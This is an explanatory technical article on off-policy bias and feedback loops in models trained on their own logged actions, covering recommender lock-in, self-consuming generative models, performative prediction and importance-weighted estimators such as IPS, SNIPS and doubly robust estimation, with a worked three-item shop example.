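# Off-policy bias and feedback loops in models trained on their own logged actions

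## The setting: a model that learns from what it chose to show

A recommender system is software that picks the few items a person will see from a large catalogue, such as products in a shop, videos in a feed or stories on a news page. Most such systems learn from data, much of it generated by their own operation. The system shows an item, the person clicks or scrolls past, the operator stores the event, and hours or weeks later the operator trains the next version of the model on the stored events. Off-policy bias is the error that enters at this training step because the stored events cover only the items that the old version chose to show. When the new version goes live, its choices produce the data for its successor. This cycle is the feedback loop, and it can make the bias grow from one version to the next.

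Researchers call the rule that does the choosing a policy. Given a context (who the user is, what they did before, the time of day), a policy assigns each possible action a probability. The deployed policy whose choices filled the log is the logging policy, and the policy that someone now wants to train or assess with that log is the target policy. Ebrahimzadeh, Baharlouei and Bagherjeiran (2026), in *Representation Curriculum*, a study of search ranking at eBay, write the cycle in one line:

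$$\pi_t \longrightarrow \mathcal{D}_t \longrightarrow \pi_{t+1}$$

Policy $t$ produces dataset $t$, which trains policy $t+1$. This cycle can repeat quickly. Meta's *Scaling Instagram Explore recommendations system* (2023) describes retraining the ranking models every hour.

Recommendation is the best-documented case, but the same structure appears wherever a model is trained on the results of its own actions. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes a Microsoft service that chose news stories for a front page and was also applied to deciding how many minutes to wait before rebooting an unresponsive cloud machine. If the machine is rebooted after two minutes, nobody learns whether it would have recovered by itself in the third.

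### What a log entry holds

A complete log entry has four parts, which Agarwal and colleagues write as $(x, a, r, p)$: the context $x$, the action taken $a$, the outcome or reward $r$ (often 1 for a click and 0 for none), and the propensity $p$, which is the probability that the logging policy would choose that action in that context. In *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline*, Saito, Matsutani and colleagues (2020) published about 26 million such entries from ZOZOTOWN, a large Japanese fashion site. In one sample row, a user clicked item 32 in the centre of three slots. The propensity was 0.0871, so the policy had about a 9% chance of putting that item there.

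The propensity is easy to lose if it isn't recorded when the model makes its choice. The operator may overwrite the model an hour later, and nobody can work out the propensity from the outcome. Many research datasets also lack a record of what was shown. *LoopMemGR* (2026) points out that public datasets like the Amazon collections list the items people interacted with but omit what the shop showed them. It gets its exposure history from a simulated recommender that replays each customer's past.

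In a labelled dataset, the label "cat" on a photograph can be used to grade any answer, including one no model has ever given. A log entry can only be used to grade the answer that was shown. If a news site led with a sports story and the reader clicked, the operator learned something about that story but nothing about the politics story that could have run in its place. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, identify two resulting problems. The log is biased, because most of it consists of the actions the old policy favoured, and it is incomplete, because it contains no feedback on actions the policy didn't take. Collecting more data with the same policy fixes neither problem.

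Both kinds of data can occur in the life of a single product. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let Bandit Feedback Pull Continual LLM-Recommender Updates Off Target*, work on recommenders built from large language models. Before launch, each of their training examples pairs a customer's history with the next item that customer really took. After launch there is only the item the deployed model put forward, and whether the customer responded. Anyone who trains on that item as if it were the right answer is using pseudo ground truth: it has the form of a label, yet all it certifies is that the logging policy picked it. (The pre-launch labels are cleaner, though hardly pure. Customers usually took that next item in a shop that was already recommending things.)

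### From catalogue to log

Most of what a policy could have shown never appears in the log. Suppose someone posts a video on Instagram about repairing clarinets, and a particular user would love it. To reach that user through Explore, Instagram's discovery page, the video must first pass retrieval, a lightweight search that selects candidates from billions of posts, largely by their similarity to posts and authors the user has already engaged with. Meta's *Instagram Explore AI system*, a disclosure page updated in June 2026, puts the output at up to 1,500 posts, which is fewer than two in every million. If this user has never engaged with anything like clarinet repair, the video probably drops out here, before any ranking model has scored it.

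Retrieval can be a severe filter even when the catalogue is much smaller. In *Decision4Rec* (2026), a trained recommender selected 30 candidates per user, and these included the item the user took next for only 11.9% to 23.4% of validation users, depending on the domain. A later stage can reorder the candidates but cannot rank a missing item first.

In the ranking stage on Explore, a light model cuts the candidates to 100, and a heavier one orders those by the predicted chance of a like, a save and other reactions. Taobao's video feed works in a similar way. *From Waste to Discovery* (Fan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reports that its ranker scores hundreds of candidates per request, many of which are not shown because positions are limited. The ranker trains overwhelmingly on items that were shown, and its scores are less accurate for unfamiliar material. Predicted clicks exceeded actual clicks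 by 14.7% in categories the user had not met recently, against 4.2% elsewhere. The error favoured unfamiliar items, so thin data does not always mean a low score. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the model using the average response of people who already engage with the category when it lacks personal history. The comparison requires actual clicks, which only shown items can have, so nobody can tell from the log how inaccurate the scores are for the other items.

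After the model ranks the items, the platform applies rules that have little to do with the user's taste. Meta removes or demotes potentially harmful posts and may forbid two posts in a row from the same author. Castells and Jannach (2023), in *Recommender Systems*, mention marketing constraints. On an advertising platform, an auction also affects what is shown, and an item can be left out because its seller bid too little. These interventions can also corrupt the log entry. Editors at Microsoft's MSN news site sometimes lock a breaking story in place, and Agarwal and colleagues found that typical systems then record only the editors' choice, so a probability taken from the model would be attached to a choice the model did not make.

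If the clarinet video has come this far, it gets a position on the page. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (Chen, Dong et al., 2020) defines position bias as people's tendency to interact with items higher up a list regardless of how relevant those items are. One cause is visibility, since eye-tracking studies find that people examine only the first few entries of a vertical list. Another is trust, because people take a high rank as a sign of quality. The user's attention is the last filter, but the log records only that an item was on the screen, not whether anyone looked at it.

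A missing click is hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues give two explanations for a user having no interaction with an item: the item does not suit the user, or the user never knew of it. A record of exposures separates items that were never shown from those that were shown and drew no reaction. The latter case, called a no-response, is still ambiguous because the user may dislike the item, or may have been in a hurry, looking at another post, or planning to come back later. Delay also causes errors, since rewards can take from seconds to days to arrive. If the operator closes the entry too early, a slow purchase counts as a no-response while a quick click on a sensational headline counts as a success. Agarwal and colleagues addressed this by holding every entry for the same length of time before training on it. Positive responses are more reliable but still imperfect. Castells and Jannach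 note that a past purchase does not necessarily mean the buyer liked the item.

Past exposure also affects the model through its inputs. The signals Meta lists for Explore include how many people have seen a post and how many clicked after being shown it. Ebrahimzadeh and colleagues separate such historical signals from content signals, like an item's price or its match to the query, which exist whether or not anyone has seen the item. Historical click rates predict the logged outcomes very well, so the model comes to rely on them early in training. Once the scores of better and worse items are far apart, the remaining error is small, and training adjusts the weights on the content signals little further. A new listing has no history, so the model must score it using the content signals, which it learned least about. Correcting only the labels would not remove this effect.

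### Learning from another policy's data

Learning is on-policy when the data come from the policy being trained, and off-policy when they come from another policy. In an A/B test, an operator runs two policies live on randomly chosen users, which gives on-policy data about both. But the test takes time and money and exposes users to a policy that may be worse, which is the main reason to reuse old logs.

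The difference shows up in the policy gradient, the standard rule for training a policy from rewards. Let $\theta$ stand for the model's adjustable parameters and $J$ for the average reward the policy would earn if deployed. Then

$$\nabla_\theta J(\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; a \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, r(x,a)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x) \,\big]$$

In this formula, the policy chooses an action for a given context, and the parameters are then adjusted in proportion to the observed reward to make that action more probable. A negative reward makes the action less probable. The subscript on the $\mathbb{E}$ means that the actions must come from $\pi_\theta$, the policy in training, but a log holds actions drawn from the logging policy. If logged actions are used unaltered, those the logging policy favoured get more adjustments simply because they appear more often.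 The classical correction is importance weighting, which rescales each entry using its propensity.

### Three items and three training rules

Suppose a shop has three items and one slot to show them in, and for simplicity all its visitors have the same tastes. The logging policy shows item A 70% of the time, B 20% and C 10%. The true click rates are in the reverse order: 10% for A, 12% for B and 15% for C. These rates are high compared with those on ZOZOTOWN, which were around 0.5%. In 1,000 exposures, the shop can expect the following:

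| Item | Exposures | True click rate | Clicks | No-responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | 10% | 70 | 630 |
| B | 200 | 12% | 24 | 176 |
| C | 100 | 15% | 15 | 85 |

Ranking the items by clicks gives A, B, C, the reverse of their true order. A, the worst item, collects 64% of all clicks because it had 70% of the exposures. The shop gets 109 clicks per 1,000 exposures, but would get 150 if it showed C every time.

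Dividing clicks by exposures ranks the items correctly in this example, but the general problem is harder. With only 100 exposures, C's measured click rate has a standard error of about 3.6 percentage points, so an unlucky sample could still rank it below A. Real contexts differ between visitors and seldom repeat, so there are rarely many identical exposures to average over. If the logging policy never shows an item D, its measured rate is undefined because it has no exposures to divide by.

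Three simple ways of training on this log differ only in the number that takes the place of the reward in the policy gradient.

The crudest rule counts every logged action as 1, clicked or not, so the new model learns to predict what the old one showed. Meta did something close to this when it trained Explore's light first-stage ranker to predict which posts the heavy second-stage ranker would place at the top. This is a sensible way to approximate the heavy ranker with less computation, but the training target doesn't directly include the user's reaction.

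A second rule copies only the clicked exposures, counting a click as 1 and no response as 0. This is the policy gradient applied to logged actions without correction. It uses only 109 of the 1,000 entries.

The third rule gives clicked items a reward of +1, which makes the model more likely to recommend them, and items that drew no response a reward of −1, which makes it less likely to. Kim and colleagues tested a version in which the model generates new recommendations during training and receives +1 for matching a clicked exposure, −1 for matching one that drew no response, and 0 for anything else. With on-policy data, the choice between the second and third rules would affect only the size of the average step and the noise around it, because adding the same constant to every reward leaves the average policy gradient unchanged. This is no longer guaranteed once the policy being trained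 differs from the one that produced the log. In the example, the third rule makes the model less likely to recommend the item shown in 891 of the 1,000 entries, and in 630 of those the item is A.

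## Mathematical models of the loop

The three-item shop is small enough to simulate by hand. Its logging policy shows item A 70% of the time, B 20% and C 10%, and visitors click on them at rates of 10%, 12% and 15%. Suppose that in each round the shop serves the current policy, trains a new one on that round's log alone, and deploys it for the next round. Let $\pi_t(a)$ be the probability that the policy in round $t$ shows item $a$, and let $r(a)$ be the item's click rate, which stays fixed. Assume at first that each log is so large that chance has no effect.

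### Copying every exposure

A model trained to predict what the old policy showed will match the shares in the log, and those shares are the old policy's probabilities:

$$\pi_{t+1}(a) = \pi_t(a)$$

The shop's shares stay at 70%, 20% and 10%, and it gets 109 clicks per 1,000 exposures indefinitely. The formula does not include click rates, so C's higher click rate does not increase its share.

This holds only while the shop serves the model's probabilities unchanged. Most generative models have a temperature setting, $T$, which makes their output more or less random by raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results to add up to one. A temperature below 1 makes likely outputs even more likely. For example, a temperature of one half squares the probabilities, which turns 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 into 0.49, 0.04 and 0.01, or about 91%, 7% and 2% after rescaling. The next model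 copies those shares, and applying the same temperature again raises A's share to 99.3%. After two rounds, without any influence from clicks, the shop shows almost only A, the worst item.

Marchi, Soatto and colleagues (2024), in *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning*, studied a version of the loop in which the model's outputs are added to a dataset and nothing is removed, so the original data make up an ever smaller share of it. Unless enough outside data are added at each step, the model degenerates at any temperature other than exactly 1. It collapses to a few outputs if the temperature is below 1, while at higher temperatures it eventually gives a large set of outputs the same probability and loses what it had learned about which of them are common.

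### Copying clicked exposures

Now let the model train only on the exposures that drew a click. In a large log, item $a$ collects clicks in proportion to $\pi_t(a)\,r(a)$, the chance that the policy shows it times the chance that a visitor then clicks. The fitted model matches those shares:

$$\pi_{t+1}(a) = \frac{\pi_t(a)\, r(a)}{\sum_b \pi_t(b)\, r(b)}$$

In the first round the products are 0.070, 0.024 and 0.015. Dividing each by their sum, 0.109, gives 64%, 22% and 14%. Training longer on the same log won't move the model beyond these shares, because they already fit the log best. To shift them further, the shop has to deploy the new policy and collect a new log. After $t$ rounds each item's probability is proportional to $\pi_0(a)\,r(a)^t$. A starts out seven times as likely as C, but C gains on it by a factor of 1.5 per round and overtakes it in the fifth.

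| Rounds of retraining | A | B | C | Clicks per 1,000 exposures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0% | 20.0% | 10.0% | 109 |
| 1 | 64.2% | 22.0% | 13.8% | 111 |
| 5 | 35.8% | 25.4% | 38.8% | 124 |
| 10 | 9.1% | 16.1% | 74.8% | 141 |
| 20 | 0.2% | 2.2% | 97.5% | 149 |

B's share rises at first and then falls. An item gains share only while its click rate is above the shop's average, and the average passes B's 12% in the fourth round.

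With unlimited data the average click rate $J_t$ can never go down. Working out the average under the new policy gives

$$J_{t+1} = J_t + \frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_t}[r]}{J_t}$$

where the variance measures how much click rates differ among the items the policy shows. Improvement is fastest when the policy shows a mixture of good and bad items, and it stops when every item still on show has the same click rate.

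This procedure is the simplest case of reward-weighted regression, which fits a new policy to the old policy's actions, weighting each action by the reward that followed. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, proved that it finds the best policy even when actions have long-run consequences, as they do for a robot navigating through rooms. In that setting, the total reward expected after an action replaces the click rate. The proof requires positive rewards, a starting policy that gives every action some probability, exact knowledge of the expected rewards, and a model flexible enough to represent any policy. Each round must also use actions from the current policy, so the theorem does not cover training on old logs.

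The derivation requires positive rewards, which one can always get by adding a constant. In an on-policy gradient the constant has no effect on the average step, but here it changes how fast one option gains on another. If the shop scored a no-response as 1 and a click as 2, C would gain on A by a factor of only 1.15/1.10 per round and would need 44 rounds to overtake it. Scoring no-responses as −1 breaks the derivation because the weighted fit then has no best solution.

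### Small logs and greedy serving

If the shop has only 100 exposures a round, it shows C about ten times, and the chance that none of those ten visitors clicks is $0.85^{10}$, or 20%. In that case the training data contain no examples of C, the fitted probability is zero, and the next policy never shows C again, even though it is the better item. B, with 20 exposures, has an 8% chance of being lost in the same way, and A has almost none. At 1,000 exposures a round the risk for C is negligible, but only because its click rate is so high. At ZOZOTOWN's rate of about 0.5%, an item with 100 exposures has a 61% chance of getting no clicks.

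Copying every exposure also becomes risky when logs are finite. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, models public text as a corpus that successive language models both learn from and write into. In the simplest version, copying a finite sample is identical to Wright–Fisher drift, the standard account in population genetics of how gene variants spread or vanish by chance. If a word makes up a share $p$ of the corpus and the next model writes $M$ words, the chance that the word is missing from the new batch is

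$$(1-p)^M$$

A word's expected share stays the same from one round to the next, so rare words disappear only by chance. When each batch replaces the whole corpus, a word missing from one batch cannot return. In the shop example, the same process eventually leaves a single item. Because each item's expected share stays constant, its chance of being the last one left equals its starting share, which is 70% for A and 10% for C. Keeping old data weakens the effect. If a batch replaces only half the corpus, a word missing from that batch loses half its share but can recover.

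A policy that always shows its top item can get stuck even without bad luck. If it shows A every time, even an infinite log contains nothing about C. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) gives a related result for models whose predictions join a training set alongside human-labelled examples. In that analysis, a model that samples from what it has learned can keep the growth of bias bounded however long the loop runs, while a model that always outputs its top prediction has no such guarantee.

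The outcome changes at a threshold between sampling and always choosing the top item. Suppose the shop's model copies clicked exposures, but the shop raises the model's probabilities to a power $s$ before sampling items to show. If $x$ is the model's probability for C divided by its probability for A, one round turns $x$ into $1.5\,x^s$, and $x$ starts at one seventh. C eventually wins at $s = 1.2$ because its better click rate outweighs the sharpening, but A wins at $s = 1.25$. These powers correspond to temperatures of 0.83 and 0.80.

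### When some items are harder to notice

In the shop, every visitor sees the item on offer. Gupta, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Correcting Exposure Bias for Link Recommendation*, dropped that assumption for systems that suggest papers to cite. In their example, a machine learning researcher comes across machine learning papers with probability 0.9 and physics papers with probability 0.6, and would cite either kind with probability 0.8 after seeing it. The citation record then shows rates of 0.72 and 0.48 for papers that are equally relevant. (They call the chance of coming across a paper its propensity, although it describes the reader's surroundings and not a logging policy's choice.)

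Their theorem sorts papers into equally large categories. The system makes one recommendation for each paper, citations arise only from recommendations, and each category's share of the next round's recommendations is proportional to the citations it has just received. Write $q_v$ for the chance that an author both sees and cites a recommended paper from category $v$. As the categories grow large, the share of $v$ in the recommendations that go to either $v$ or $w$ approaches

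$$1 - \frac{1}{1 + c^{\,t}}, \qquad c = \frac{q_v}{q_w}$$

This is the same clicked-exposure formula, starting from an equal split. For the two fields $c$ is 1.5, so machine learning makes up 88% of the recommendations after five rounds and 98% after ten, although physics papers are just as relevant. The outcome depends on the product of visibility and relevance, so a field that few authors come across can still come to dominate the recommendations if its papers are relevant enough.

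If the system can estimate how likely authors are to see each kind of paper, it can use inverse propensity scoring (IPS) to divide that factor out. Gupta and colleagues show that $c$ then becomes the ratio of the citation probabilities alone, and the two fields stay level. They stay level only because their citation probabilities are equal. Otherwise, the correction can change which field wins but does not stop the narrowing. If the probabilities were 0.8 and 0.7, for example, the corrected system would still give the first field 79% after ten rounds and nearly everything in the end.

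### Retraining on the outputs that users choose

Generative models can run the same loop without a catalogue. The image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for each prompt and the user picks one to enlarge. A public dataset called JourneyDB collects the enlarged ones, and future models may train on them. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, represent this as a user who sees $K$ outputs and picks output $x$ with probability proportional to $e^{r(x)}$, where $r(x)$ is a fixed reward. As $K$ grows, retraining on the picks approaches

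$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}$$

so $e^{r(x)}$ plays the part of the click rate. The conclusions carry over as well. For any $K$ of at least two, the average of $e^r$ rises each round by at least an amount proportional to its variance, and the variance shrinks to zero. If the first model gives some probability to the outputs with the highest reward, the process converges to those outputs alone, in the proportions they had at the start. The proof assumes unlimited data and a model that can represent any distribution.

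Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tunes a language model toward a score fitted to people's preferences, with a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. With large $K$, $t$ rounds of retraining on users' picks give the same model as RLHF with a penalty weight of $1/t$. The equivalent penalty therefore weakens with every round, even though nobody has set out to optimise for preferences.

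The loop can amplify a trait that the reward does not directly measure. Ferbach and colleagues retrained an image model on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and kept the outputs that a classifier labelled most confidently. This reward was not directly linked to any class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the mix of classes became steadily more uneven. When one third of the training data were selected outputs and the rest were real photographs, the classes stayed roughly balanced, while the average reward still rose before levelling off.

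Their theorem on real data is weaker than this experimental result. It bounds how far the model can move from the reference data only if selected outputs make up less than $1/K$ of the training set, or a quarter for a choice among four images. The outcome also depends on who does the selecting. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports that a limited amount of real data failed to protect the model in tests where some of the selection was malicious.

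### When tastes change as well

So far, visitors' preferences have stayed fixed. The log narrows, which limits what the next model can learn, but people still like C best. Exposure can also change preferences. Someone who keeps seeing cooking videos may come to like them more, which would change $r(a)$.

The two loops are hard to tell apart in a log because both concentrate clicks on whatever the policy already shows, but they need different remedies. If only the data have narrowed, a large enough round of randomised exposure will recover the click rates of 10%, 12% and 15%, and the next model can learn from those. If tastes have changed, the same round will measure the new tastes accurately but won't show what people liked before.

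In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) isolated the change in tastes by considering a system that shows one item repeatedly. The user's interest in the item is a number $\mu_t$. In their simulations, the click probability is $1/(1+e^{-\mu_t})$, and interest rises by a small step after a click and falls by the same step otherwise. When interest is 0, a rise and a fall are equally likely. At 1, the click probability is 73%, so interest tends to rise, which makes further clicks more likely. Below 0, interest tends to fall, and clicks become less likely.

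They define two kinds of degeneration. Interest is weakly degenerate if its distance from the starting value exceeds every bound at some time, and strongly degenerate if that distance tends to infinity. Weak degeneration requires little more than a threshold above which interest always has some chance of rising and below which it always has some chance of falling. An interest that keeps returning to its starting point is still weakly degenerate if its swings eventually pass every bound. Strong degeneration is closer to what people mean by an echo chamber. It requires that the steps be bounded and that interest rise on average by at least a fixed amount per step when it is high, and fall by at least a fixed amount when it is low. A user who tires of a topic after seeing too much of it would violate the requirement that high interest keep rising on average.

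When the conditions hold for every item, the recommender controls only how fast the user's interests become extreme. This happens quickly if the system predicts those interests exactly and always serves the top items, and slowly if it picks items at random. Exploration adds noise that dilutes the reinforcement, but it can also help the system find the items whose appeal grows fastest. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the system can prevent degeneration only by showing each item a limited number of times, which requires the supply of new items to grow at least linearly with time.

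That conclusion depends on users who never forget. Khritankov and Pilkevich (2021), in *Existence Conditions for Hidden Feedback Loops in Online Recommender Systems*, first added random noise with an average of zero to the user's interests, and interest still grew without limit. They then let users lose interest at random. If a loss occurs with probability $q$ per step and a fraction $s$ of the interest survives it, average interest in an item that the user liked at the start stays below

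$$\mathbb{E}[\delta]\left(\frac{1}{(1-s)\,q} - 1\right)$$

where $\delta$ is the size of a step. With their average step of 0.005, a 1% chance of loss and nothing surviving, the limit is about 0.5, which corresponds to a click probability of 62%. A fixed catalogue is then harmless, at least in this respect. Both results assume that the system eventually settles on one set of items to show, although the simulations gave similar results for policies that never settled.

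*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) combines the two loops. Users choose among a model's outputs, the model retrains on their choices, and their preferences then move part of the way toward the model's average output. If the model trains only on these choices, it can end up producing a single output, which users like best, and any output can be the one that remains. Wei and colleagues call this winner lock-in and say that it happens to any output with a sufficient initial advantage. But when the outputs have no features in common, their theorem covers only an output that already makes up more than 87.5% of what the model produces and that users already strongly prefer.

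Their main experiment started much further from collapse. Airplanes initially made up about 10% of a model's CIFAR-10 images, and the simulated users began with a pure preference for airplanes. After 20 rounds, more than 95% of the images were airplanes. When the users began with a preference for cats, the images converged on cats instead. However, the users favored the class that came to dominate from the start, and their preferences moved only 1% of the way toward the model's output in each round. Fixed preferences would have produced much the same collapse, so the experiment is weak evidence for the new part of the theory.

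Mixing in enough reference data makes the system converge to the same equilibrium from any starting point. The formal condition for this allows less than a sixth of the training data to come from the model even when users choose almost at random, and about one part in ten billion at the sharpness of choice used in the experiments. In practice, a mixture with 10% model output stayed close to balanced, so the real limit is much higher. The composition of the reference data also matters. In single runs, a reference set weighted toward four protected classes kept each of them above a target of 8% when two thirds of the training data came from the model. An evenly balanced reference set missed the target for all four classes even when only half the data came from the model.

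### Stable models and optimal models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of retraining that covers both loops. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. A bank that expects a customer to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Let $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ be the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters $\theta$, and let $\ell$ be the loss, a measure of prediction error. Retraining then means

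$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\, \ell(Z;\theta)$$

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower loss when each is evaluated on the data it produces.

A coin example shows the gap between a stable model and an optimal one. A feature $X$ is either +1 or −1, the model predicts a probability of $\tfrac12 + \theta X$, and the true probability is $\tfrac12 + \mu X + \varepsilon\theta X$, where $\varepsilon$ measures the model's influence. Retraining with squared error sets $\theta_{t+1} = \mu + \varepsilon\theta_t$. If $\mu$ and $\varepsilon$ are both 0.2 and $\theta$ starts at zero, it rises to 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248, approaching the stable value $\mu/(1-\varepsilon) = 0.25$. When $X$ is +1, the stable model predicts 75%, and the event happens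 75% of the time. The optimal value of $\theta$ is $\mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$, or one third. With that value, the model predicts 83% for an event that happens 77% of the time, yet its squared error is lower, at 0.183 against 0.188, because its more extreme predictions push the true probabilities further from 50%, which makes outcomes easier to predict. Optimal here refers only to prediction error, and the people affected may be no better off.

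Retraining converges to a unique stable model if $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$. Here $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data can shift when the parameters change, $\gamma$ measures how sharply the loss curves upward around its minimum, and $\beta$ limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes with the parameters and the data. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. Every stable model also lies within $2L_z\varepsilon/\gamma$ of every optimal one, where $L_z$ limits how fast the loss changes with the data. Convergence is not guaranteed if any of the conditions fails, which the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) also stresses. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 1 whenever the model predicts less than one half and 0 otherwise, so retraining makes the prediction alternate between 1 and 0 forever.

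The shop that copies clicked exposures has three stable policies, one for each item. Retraining changes neither "always show A", which gets 100 clicks per 1,000 exposures, nor "always show C", which gets 150, so a stable policy may still be the worst one available. The theorem allows only one stable point, so its conditions must fail here. The theory also requires that deploying the same model twice produces the same data, which is not the case when users' tastes depend on everything they have seen before.

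### Lock-in or improvement

Multiplying each item's probability by its score can lead to improvement or lock-in, and both end with the shop showing one item. Click rates determine which item that is in the good case, while the starting probabilities determine it in lock-in. With unlimited data, C wins from almost any start. If it had begun at 1%, with B at 20% and A at 79%, it would have taken the lead after 14 rounds instead of five. For the outcome not to depend on the start, every item needs a positive initial probability, there must be enough data for rare items to collect clicks, and any sharpening must be too weak to cancel the better item's advantage. Users benefit only if the score also reflects what they want, without a bonus for visibility, and what they want doesn't change to match what the policy shows.

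Large recommenders are far from meeting these conditions. On Instagram Explore, retrieval alone leaves most posts with no chance of being shown to a given user on a given visit. Click rates are low, and a ranker that sorts by score behaves more like the greedy policy than like a sampler. However, most of these theorems treat each item or category as separate, while a real model also uses an item's content to score it. Such a model can give a high score to an item it has never shown, so an item like C could be shown again, but a log without C cannot be used to check whether that score is right.

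## Mathematical results on reweighting logged actions

In the three-item shop's log, A, B and C have 70%, 20% and 10% of the exposures, and the overall click rate is 10.9%. Suppose the owner wants to predict the click rate of a policy that shows each item equally often, without running it. That policy's true click rate is 12.3%, the plain average of the items' rates of 10%, 12% and 15%. But the owner doesn't know those rates, and A's share of the log is far more than the third it would have under the new policy.

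Importance weighting restores the proportions by multiplying the reward of each logged action by the target policy's probability of that action divided by the propensity. For the equal-shares policy, the weight is 0.48 for A (one third divided by 0.7), 1.67 for B and 3.33 for C. In 1,000 exposures, A's 70 clicks then count as 33.3, B's 24 as 40 and C's 15 as 50, for a total of 123.3, or a click rate of 12.3%.

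Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) is the average of these weighted rewards over the $n$ entries of a log, with $\pi$ as the target policy and $\pi_0$ as the logging policy:

$$\hat V_{\text{IPS}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, r_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i \mid x_i)}$$

The estimate is unbiased, which means that its average over all the logs that chance could have produced equals the true value. If $r(x,a)$ is the average reward of action $a$ in context $x$, the proof takes two lines:

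$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_0}\big[w\, r\big] = \sum_a \pi_0(a \mid x)\,\frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi_0(a \mid x)}\, r(x,a)$$

$$= \sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\, r(x,a)$$

The cancellation works only if the recorded propensity is correct. If the log lists C's propensity as 20% when the real chance was 10%, C's clicks count half as much as they should. The logging policy must also have full support, meaning that it gives some probability to every action the target policy might take.

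### The cost in variance

IPS is right on average, but a single log can give a poor estimate. With 1,000 entries, the estimate for the equal-shares policy has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. Running the policy on 1,000 visitors would give a standard error of 1.0 points, and the log would need about 2,200 entries to match that. To match a run of 1,000 visitors for a policy that always shows C, the log would need about 11,600 entries, because C appears in only a tenth of the log and each click on it has a weight of 10.

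The variance has no upper limit as propensities approach zero. If the shop had shown C with a probability of 0.1%, its weight under the equal-shares policy would be 333. One click on C in 1,000 entries would then add 33 percentage points to the estimate, and no clicks would add nothing, although C's correct contribution is 5 percentage points.

The simplest remedy is to cap the weights at some limit $M$:

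$$\hat V_{M}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min\{M, w_i\}\, r_i$$

A lower cap reduces the variance but increases the bias. Swaminathan and Joachims suggest, as a rule of thumb, a cap near the ratio of the largest to the smallest propensity, which is 7 for the shop. That cap doesn't affect the equal-shares policy, but it lowers C's weight under the always-C policy from 10 to 7. The standard error of the always-C estimate falls from 3.8 points to 2.7, but the estimate itself falls from 15% to 10.5%, which makes the best policy look slightly worse than the incumbent. When rewards are zero or more, capping can only make a policy look worse, but when they are negative, it leaves out some of the losses and makes the policy look better.

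Self-normalised IPS (SNIPS) divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of entries:

$$\hat V_{\text{SNIPS}}(\pi) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, r_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The weights should average 1, which follows from setting every reward to 1 in the proof above. If their average is higher by chance, the IPS estimate is usually too high as well, and dividing by that average removes part of the error. For example, if A happened to get 680 exposures and C 120, with clicks at the usual rates, IPS would give 13.2% and SNIPS 12.5%.

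SNIPS is biased in small logs, but the bias shrinks as the log grows. With a single entry, the weight cancels and the estimate is that entry's reward. Another advantage of SNIPS is that adding a constant to every reward does not affect its precision. If the shop scores a no-response as 1 and a click as 2, instead of 0 and 1, the standard error of IPS rises from 1.5 points to 3.6, while the SNIPS estimate rises by exactly 1 and stays as precise as before.

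Doubly robust estimation starts from a model $\hat r(x,a)$ that predicts the reward of every action, and uses the weighted log only to correct the model's errors:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\sum_{a}\pi(a \mid x_i)\,\hat r(x_i,a) + w_i\big(r_i - \hat r(x_i,a_i)\big)\Big]$$

Suppose the shop's model predicts click rates of 10% for A, 12% for B and, wrongly, 12% for C. From these predictions alone, the estimate for the equal-shares policy is 11.3%. The log has 15 clicks on C, three more than the model predicted. Each extra click has a weight of 3.33, and together they add the missing percentage point. The corrected estimate is unbiased if either the propensities or the model's predictions are right. If both are wrong, it can be biased, and a poor model may also add variance.

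A single constant can take the place of the reward model. This constant is a baseline, $\beta$, and the estimate becomes

$$\hat V_{\beta}(\pi) = \beta + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,(r_i - \beta)$$

Any baseline fixed in advance leaves IPS unbiased. Gupta, Jeunen and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Baseline Corrections for Off-Policy Contextual Bandits*, derived the baseline that minimizes the variance of the estimate, which is the covariance of $w$ and $wr$ divided by the variance of $w$. In their simulations, IPS with this baseline gave smaller errors than doubly robust estimation with a full reward model. Jeunen and Gupta (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, proved that it is also at least as accurate as SNIPS in large logs. With that much data, SNIPS behaves like IPS with a baseline fixed at the target policy's value, which is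 seldom the best baseline.

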